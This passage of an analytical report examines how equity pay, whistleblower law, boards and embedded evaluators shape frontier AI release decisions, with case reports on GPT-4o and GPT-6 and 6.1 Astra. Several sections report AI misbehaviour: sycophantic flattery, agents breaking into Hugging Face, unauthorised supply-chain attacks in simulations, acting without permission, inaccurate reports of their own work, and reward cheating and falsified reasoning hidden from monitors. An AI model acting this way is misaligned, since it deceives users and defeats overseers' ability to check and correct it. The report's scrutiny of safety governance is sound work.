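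California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report. Imre would clearly qualify, but Leila might not, because looking for faults is only part of her job. Other staff can rely on California's general protection for people who report broken laws. Anthropic's staff also gained the federal protection for employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. That would cover someone who reported a misleading statement to investors about a model's safety, but probably not someone who reported an early launch that the company had described honestly.

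A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard these protections can be to apply. The company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right because they don't know what information the three handled, but staff who fear being fired may keep quiet either way.

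### Who can stop a release

All five companies have published frameworks that describe how they assess a dangerous model. The table summarises the arrangements in the 2025 versions, some of which the companies have since rewritten. It also shows who holds power over the decision-maker.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety teams, then a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes a recommendation | The chief executive or someone he names | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
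| Anthropic | Internal safety and security teams | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety teams and internal review councils | Senior management | Alphabet's management and board, whose founders hold about half of the votes |
| Meta | Internal teams from several disciplines | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
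| xAI | Staff whom it names as owners of particular risks | Management | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX |

Imre would work in one of the teams in the second column. At each company, the people who assess a model advise executives, who can go against their advice. At OpenAI, management also appoints the members of the advisory group. The frameworks don't cover who sets the assessors' pay or writes their performance reviews, so the public can't check whether an assessor's manager is judged on launches.

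Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, comes closest to Imre's role with real authority. He is also one of the company's seven co-founders, and Fore put each founder's wealth at more than $3.7 billion before the listing. A holding that size ties his interests closely to the company's, but not to those of people outside it. If nearly all of his wealth is in the shares, an early release that raised the share price by 0.5% would be worth at least $18 million to him on paper.

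OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power over a release. When OpenAI restructured as a more ordinary for-profit company in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise that the committee would stay with the nonprofit and could halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed the attorneys general over the restructuring, describes safety and security decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. The committee's members don't work at the company, so they rely on staff to tell them what is wrong with a model.

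A board's legal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholders, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of the 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. Staff had been due to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. We can't separate the financial motive from loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's conduct. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up, but a committee that blocked a valuable release could face a similar staff revolt.

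### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to make part of its board independent of people who profit from its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The Tech Portal reports that this is four of seven. Anthropic says the trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time. They choose their successors in consultation with the company. In late 2026 the trustees were global-health executive Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

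The trustees have no stake in the date of a release, but they don't approve releases. They advise the board and management, and their binding power is to replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. That is a slow way to influence an imminent release, but it might still affect how the chief executive treats a warning from staff if he expects the board to ask about it later.

The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Other employees get their own class of share, which can vote on only a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On that reading, people who mostly hold a great deal of equity can overrule trustees who hold none. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust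 looks like a good body for governing a company but not one built for AI safety.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a statement of intent. Shareholders who dislike a delay cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, which would lower the value of every employee's shares.

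### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The voluntary White House accord also asks companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Most of the public progress since then has been at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work and terms made public |
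|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risk with access like an employee's and publishes its results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | First evaluator to be named, through its AI business, Faculty |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Named as an evaluator in October |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on the largest training run of its kind |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that undermine their own controls |
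| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes findings |

The Anthropic entries come mostly from the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

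According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, decides whether to grant further access, and can ask for confidential material to be removed from the report. Transluce can say publicly if these limits affected its conclusions and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee.

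Transluce isn't allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including models awaiting release, so it can't use its public report to warn outsiders about a model before launch. But the committee will get the full version and can stop a release. If the timing works out, Ruth's equivalent at OpenAI could find that her directors know something about the model that they didn't learn from her own staff.

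Apollo's access has similar limits. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the deal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Transluce also says that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

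As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was seeking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

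Unlike the Gujarat factories that paid their own auditors, OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce. But OpenAI still chooses its evaluators, and Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in 2027, so it could lose the next invitation if it gets a reputation for being difficult. Accenture's position is more awkward because it is a commercial firm that Anthropic presumably pays, and it is one of the firms whose staff will take part in a $100 million training programme that Anthropic is funding. Accenture may still do the work well, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than a charity would.

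Most evaluators are nonprofits, and CNBC found in October that nobody had settled how to fund them at a larger scale. A central pool like the one in Gujarat would be one way to do it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a different worry, that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Under its terms, Transluce cannot delay a launch.

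### Should internal evaluators hold shares?

Anthropic's rule against equity applies to outsiders. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed a similar rule for AI companies' own staff. He pointed out that nearly everyone at an AI company holds equity, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone whose job is to warn of danger risks a large personal loss by doing it. Scholl suggested paying these employees in cash instead.

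Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied with the best objection he knew to paying evaluators in cash. Evaluators who hold shares and still ask for a delay are giving up money, so their colleagues have a reason to believe them. Colleagues are also more likely to see them as part of the group, and to respect a costly decision, than if the company had set them apart. Greenblatt still concluded that the companies should pay evaluators in cash, though he thought the answer depends on whether the bigger problem is evaluators failing to raise alarms or everyone else failing to listen to them.

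An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash has no financial reason to hold back, so he raises the alarm about 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. An evaluator with shares is more reluctant, and raises it about 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous if he raises the alarm | 33% | 57% |
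| Chance that it is dangerous if he doesn't | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Dangerous models he misses, out of 1,000 models | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 1,000 models | 180 | 45 |

Greenblatt's objection holds in the first row, since the shareholder's alarm is more believable. But the shareholder fails to flag four times as many dangerous models as the evaluator paid in cash. If Ruth delays a release after every alarm, she should prefer the evaluator paid in cash, unless needless delays are very expensive. If she delays only when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, she will ignore that evaluator's alarms, and all 100 dangerous models will be released, compared with 40 under the shareholder.

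One reply to Greenblatt was that a company shouldn't work like this. Evaluators should estimate the risk as objectively as they can, and the company should then respond as it had already decided to at that level of risk. If the outcome depends on how loyal an evaluator seems or how much money they are losing, the process is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect companies to have a process that good, and he thought fixing the responses in advance was harder than it sounds. The published frameworks fix some responses in advance but leave executives a good deal of discretion.

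Others objected to the cost, since young companies use shares to save cash. This objection is weak if the group is small. If OpenAI had 100 evaluators and replaced an average stock award of $1.5 million each with cash, it would spend an extra $150 million a year, or roughly 1% of its 2025 revenue. Deciding who counts as an evaluator would be much harder, because engineers like Leila also find faults and executives weigh the results. One participant would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold shares in the profits, but accepted that this might be too expensive. A narrow definition would be cheaper, but would make it harder for people to move between safety work and the rest of the company.

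A more inventive suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. Someone objected that only people with other income could afford to take the job, and that an unpaid evaluator short of money would be easy to influence. Another suggestion was equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be both safe and hugely beneficial.

Paying an evaluator in cash would not make him neutral. He might still hold shares from an earlier job, as Coxon did, or hope for a promotion from a manager who wants to launch. An evaluator with no stake in the launch may lean toward waiting too long because he fears blame if a model does damage, though in theory that bias is easier for Ruth to work with.

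Coxon's resignation fits Greenblatt's argument in one respect. Axios focused its story on the shares he gave up, and he offered the loss as a reason to trust him. But he had to leave the company to give that evidence. An evaluator who stays and asks for another month of testing loses much less, and his colleagues may not know how many shares he has.

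## Case reports: release decisions at frontier AI developers

Coxon's warning became public because he resigned and talked to reporters. Most advice about a release date stays inside the company unless someone leaks it, lawyers obtain it or the company describes it. A few release decisions since 2024 have become public in these ways.

A warning that staff gave before a release, while they still held shares, counts against the view that shares keep staff quiet. If that view were right, we would expect the people who know a model best to hide their doubts until they had left or sold their shares. The warning doesn't rule out a milder effect, in which shares lead staff to warn later or less firmly than they otherwise would. If staff warned clearly and the executive released the model anyway, we have to look at the executive's incentives instead.

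### GPT-4o and the week of tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The fullest account is a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal. According to three unnamed people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The company had already invited staff to a launch party. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

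A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, said a week had been enough to finish the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals for a few weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI hadn't cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

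The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Leaders chose the date before the tests began, the tests took a week, and staff objected. Even the dismayed employees expected the model to pass.

The fallback let the tests affect which version went out but not when. In Levitt and Snyder's model, a company pays nothing extra for a warning if it can act on the warning and still go ahead, and an evaluator at OpenAI could have reported a bad result without asking anyone to postpone the launch. But the plan covered only the faults that the tests could find in a week, so an evaluator who simply wanted more time had no result that would trigger it.

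Families who blame ChatGPT for the deaths of relatives have since sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), one family's lawyers allege that Altman made proper safety testing impossible by moving up the release deadline to compete with Google. PPC Land reports their claim that he cut months of planned testing to seven days by choosing to release the day before Google launched a competing model. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026), the complaint in a later case, alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team".

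These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit. The later complaint also quotes the employee's remark about the launch party that appeared in the Post, so it isn't a second source for that remark. The claims that Altman moved the date and overruled the team go further than the article, and would need emails or testimony to support them.

Even if the lawyers are right about the date, the shortened testing may not have caused the harm they describe. The preparedness tests covered catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, while the lawyers object to a chatbot that formed emotional bonds with its users and affirmed whatever they felt. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it still had no pre-release test for such flattery, so another month of preparedness testing would probably not have detected it.

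The case doesn't fit very well with the view that owning shares keeps staff from raising concerns. Staff complained before the launch, when OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened the vested shares of former staff who criticised the company. Their complaints didn't change the launch date. Altman owned no shares in the company, and if he did rush the launch, rivalry with Google explains it better than pay does.

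Employees' shares may have affected who heard their complaints. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" only when he resigned, days after the launch. The Post's three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. By then OpenAI had promised to leave vested shares alone, so they presumably feared losing their jobs, harming their careers or being excluded from the next share sale.

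According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI published the report on 8 August, 87 days after releasing GPT‑4o, and outsiders couldn't check the tests during that time.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to launch it. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

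OpenAI had run automated tests on the update, along with a set of safety tests that could block a launch. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some designers worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the designers named it as the problem.

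OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good numbers because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't name who decided or connect the date with any event or rival product. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

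The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both the training and the test.

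Here, too, staff spoke up, so the case counts against the simple view that holding shares silences them. Ruth could check Dana's numbers, while Imre had only an impression. Like the engineers at Thiokol, the designers would have had to prove that something was wrong. Good metrics would have outweighed a vague doubt even at a company that paid everyone in cash.

But the doubts were very mild. A designer who thought the model was harmful might still describe it as "slightly off" if he didn't want to delay a launch that his colleagues had worked on for months. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anyone did this. The company also has an interest in presenting the launch as an honest mistake, though it did publish details that embarrassed it.

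Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and to give the designers' impressions more weight.

### GPT-6 Astra

The next well-documented decisions came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Astra was not involved, according to Fortune (2026), but it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The dates below come from Axios and OpenAI's posts.

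| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, expanded its safety tests, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced a pause in some model work |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features |
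| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying users to follow within days |

A model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff found in internal evaluations that Astra might qualify. Under OpenAI's framework, the release decision belonged to Altman or someone he named. The release date depended on finishing new safeguards, and OpenAI restarted a large training run only after putting new security requirements in place.

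OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement, but the delay may have been longer or shorter, depending on the release date it had originally planned. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, and noted that OpenAI still planned to release the model.

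This advice had more effect than the designers' doubts of 2025. One likely reason is that the evaluators could compare a test result with a written threshold, so nobody had to weigh an impression against a graph. Evaluators also have less room to soften the message when a company has agreed in advance what a result will mean.

It is harder to say whether owning shares made anyone hesitate. OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing, and a delayed launch is bad news for shareholders. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing for one too, and had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Staff at both companies wanted a high share price, so that can't explain why only OpenAI paused.

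A restricted release also costs shareholders less than it seems to. Investors learn at once that the company has a very capable model, and a warning that the model is too dangerous to release in full may impress them.

Concerns remained despite the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks reach a target through the software it depends on.

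### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. This was the decision in which OpenAI's researchers publicly prevailed. They found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

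Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain didn't identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. However, it gave up less often when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off, and training a model to persist may well make it more likely to overstep its authority.

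Most of the faults were of the kind that OpenAI had promised 17 months earlier to treat as reasons to block a launch. The company kept its promise, but we can't tell whether it would have acted the same way without it.

This is the strongest case against the view that owning shares keeps staff from raising warnings. Staff who presumably held valuable shares reported bad news about a flagship product, a senior manager repeated it to the press under their own name, and the company gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day.

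But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling the launch. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, so customers already had plenty to buy. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI also meant to keep the underlying model and train it further, so most of its work wasn't wasted.

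The faults would also have hurt customers first. A business that pays an AI agent to update its accounts wants to know what the agent actually did. A company has its own reasons to fix a fault that hurts its customers, but not one that hurts only strangers. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's staff would treat a fault that endangered only outsiders.

### Mythos and Muse

In 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos models, which are very good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations instead of the public. Meta also delayed a Muse model that year over safety and security concerns, Mark Zuckerberg said in September.

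Little is public about the advice behind either decision. Both companies' own accounts are favorable to them, and Zuckerberg had a reason to publicize his, since he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta's staff also had little to lose from the delay, given the size of its advertising business. The two decisions show that developers sometimes hold models back, but not whether owning shares influences the advice staff give.

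### Other reasons to wait

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to repair its reputation. Suppose a new model would add 0.5% to the company's value, as in Leila's example, and that an embarrassing incident would normally take 1% off it. Shareholders then gain on average from the release if the chance of an incident is below 50%. If a second incident in the same summer would take off 5%, they gain only if the chance is below 10%. The same is true for Leila, who holds shares. In the months after a public failure, equity can therefore give staff a financial reason to warn about a release.

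OpenAI's framework requires protections against deceptive behaviour when staff use a powerful model heavily inside the company. Experts had already questioned whether OpenAI was following its own rules, and Fortune (2026) reported claims in February and again in July that it hadn't properly put these protections in place. If the critics were right, the break-in affected the company more than the written rule did.

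OpenAI also faced political and legal pressure. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the company, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called the incidents an emergency and wanted Altman and Amodei to testify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By late September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving the model would help OpenAI persuade a judge that it can police itself.

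Security limits are a simpler explanation for the August pauses. If a model can break into well-protected systems, its developer has to build stronger barriers around it before staff can safely work with it. The timing then depends on when engineers finish those barriers, and nobody's advice on timing matters much until they do.

Commercial timing explains the earlier cases better than the later ones. It would account for OpenAI launching GPT-4o just before Google's launch. In September 2026, the developer conference and Anthropic's launch both gave OpenAI reasons to release, but it didn't. Safety, reputation or legal pressure must have outweighed those reasons, but all three favoured delay in the same week, so this one decision can't show how much each contributed.

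Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models in November, the month it listed on the stock market, when good news would have been especially valuable to its staff. But most staff could sell only a tenth of their shares at first, so they had less to gain from a launch that month than the size of their holdings suggests.

### Staff acting together

In 2026, staff also began to press their employers as a group. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", named for the argument that developers should control how fast AI advances. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described the petition as part of a wider revolt by leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

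Signing it may have required little sacrifice from them. In Gan's model, a company gives up far less when every company slows down than when it slows down alone, because it doesn't lose ground to its rivals. An employee who holds shares could sincerely support a common slowdown and still be reluctant to tell her manager that next month's launch should wait.

The researchers Curi wrote about have unusual power because companies need them and few people can do their work. Competition for them had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, often with favourable vesting. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

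High pay may make this group more willing to speak up. A researcher whose shares have vested, and who has sold enough of them to live on, can risk annoying the chief executive. One with three rival offers can take that risk before selling any shares. Large early payments make staff more independent, but pay they would lose by leaving makes them less so. Two people with equally large awards may therefore behave quite differently.

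Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the policy changes mainly to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said instead that executives now expect regulation and would rather shape it than fight it.

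None of these victories concerned a release date. Lobbying and donations are public, so researchers can criticise them on social media without revealing a secret. A safety evaluator who objects to a launch has to do so privately or risk being fired, like the three employees OpenAI dismissed that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Evaluators may also have fewer rival job offers than the scientists who build the models, and so less power over their managers.

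Coxon's colleagues provide better evidence. Several of them publicly endorsed his concerns while they still worked at Anthropic, two months before its listing, when frightening investors could have cost them a lot of money. But they were warning about where the industry was heading, and such general warnings don't delay the release of a particular model.

### Doubts about the next models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

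The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, which can include getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false version for the people checking it. If so, Imre's evidence is becoming less reliable, and he could honestly report finding no serious fault in a model that was concealing one.

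Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and some thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the training run the company had delayed.

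More than two dozen sources is a lot for one article, and the companies didn't deny the main point. But even if all the sources worked at the two companies, they would be only about 0.3% of a combined staff of about 9,000, and the claim that "many" share their view is their own estimate. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called fears of this kind a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, though Nvidia sells chips to the same companies.

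The fear about profits concerns a choice that executives had not yet made. In the closest actual cases, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause, executives chose to wait.

Keeping a model in-house needn't be a sacrifice either. One option under discussion was to reserve the best models for the companies' own use, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. That could speed up the companies' research and keep rivals from studying or copying the models. An employee with shares might therefore find it much easier to say that a model is too dangerous to release than to say that the company should stop using it. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Researchers also warn that internal testing and use carry risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm over AI safety*.

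### The warnings nobody gave

Every case here became public because someone spoke, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often staff kept quiet. The hypothetical evaluators from the previous section show how misleading this could be. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator paid in cash raised 270 alarms, including false ones, and the evaluator paid in shares raised 105. If newspapers reported one alarm in ten, the company paying in cash would get 27 bad headlines and the company paying in shares about ten. Readers would think the company paying in shares was safer, although its evaluator had missed four times as many dangerous models.

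Departures also distort the record of what staff think. By August 2024, about 16 remained of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, who had already left, thought they had given up one by one. Suppose 15 of the 30 would have asked for more time before a typical launch, and 12 of the 14 who left were among them. Only three of the remaining 16 would then ask for more time. The share of the team in favour of waiting would fall from 50% to 19% without anyone changing their mind or holding anything back, and an executive who asked the remaining staff would find little support for delay.

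People who leave can't always explain why. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. The letter is good evidence that some people held back concerns, but not that those concerns were justified or were about release timing.

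Other gaps make conflict look more common than it is. If an employee asks for two more weeks before a release and a manager agrees, reporters are unlikely to hear of it. If the employee warns about a model that turns out to be harmless, nobody has a reason to mention the warning later. But after a death or a break-in, lawyers and journalists search the records and find the person who objected, as they did with GPT-4o. Disputes that ended badly are therefore overrepresented, while successful warnings and false alarms are mostly missing.

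Outsiders also don't know how many shares the people in these cases held, when they could sell them, or what they would have advised if they had held none. The designers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off in April 2025 may have said exactly what they believed, but OpenAI's account wouldn't include a colleague who noticed the same thing and decided it wasn't worth mentioning.
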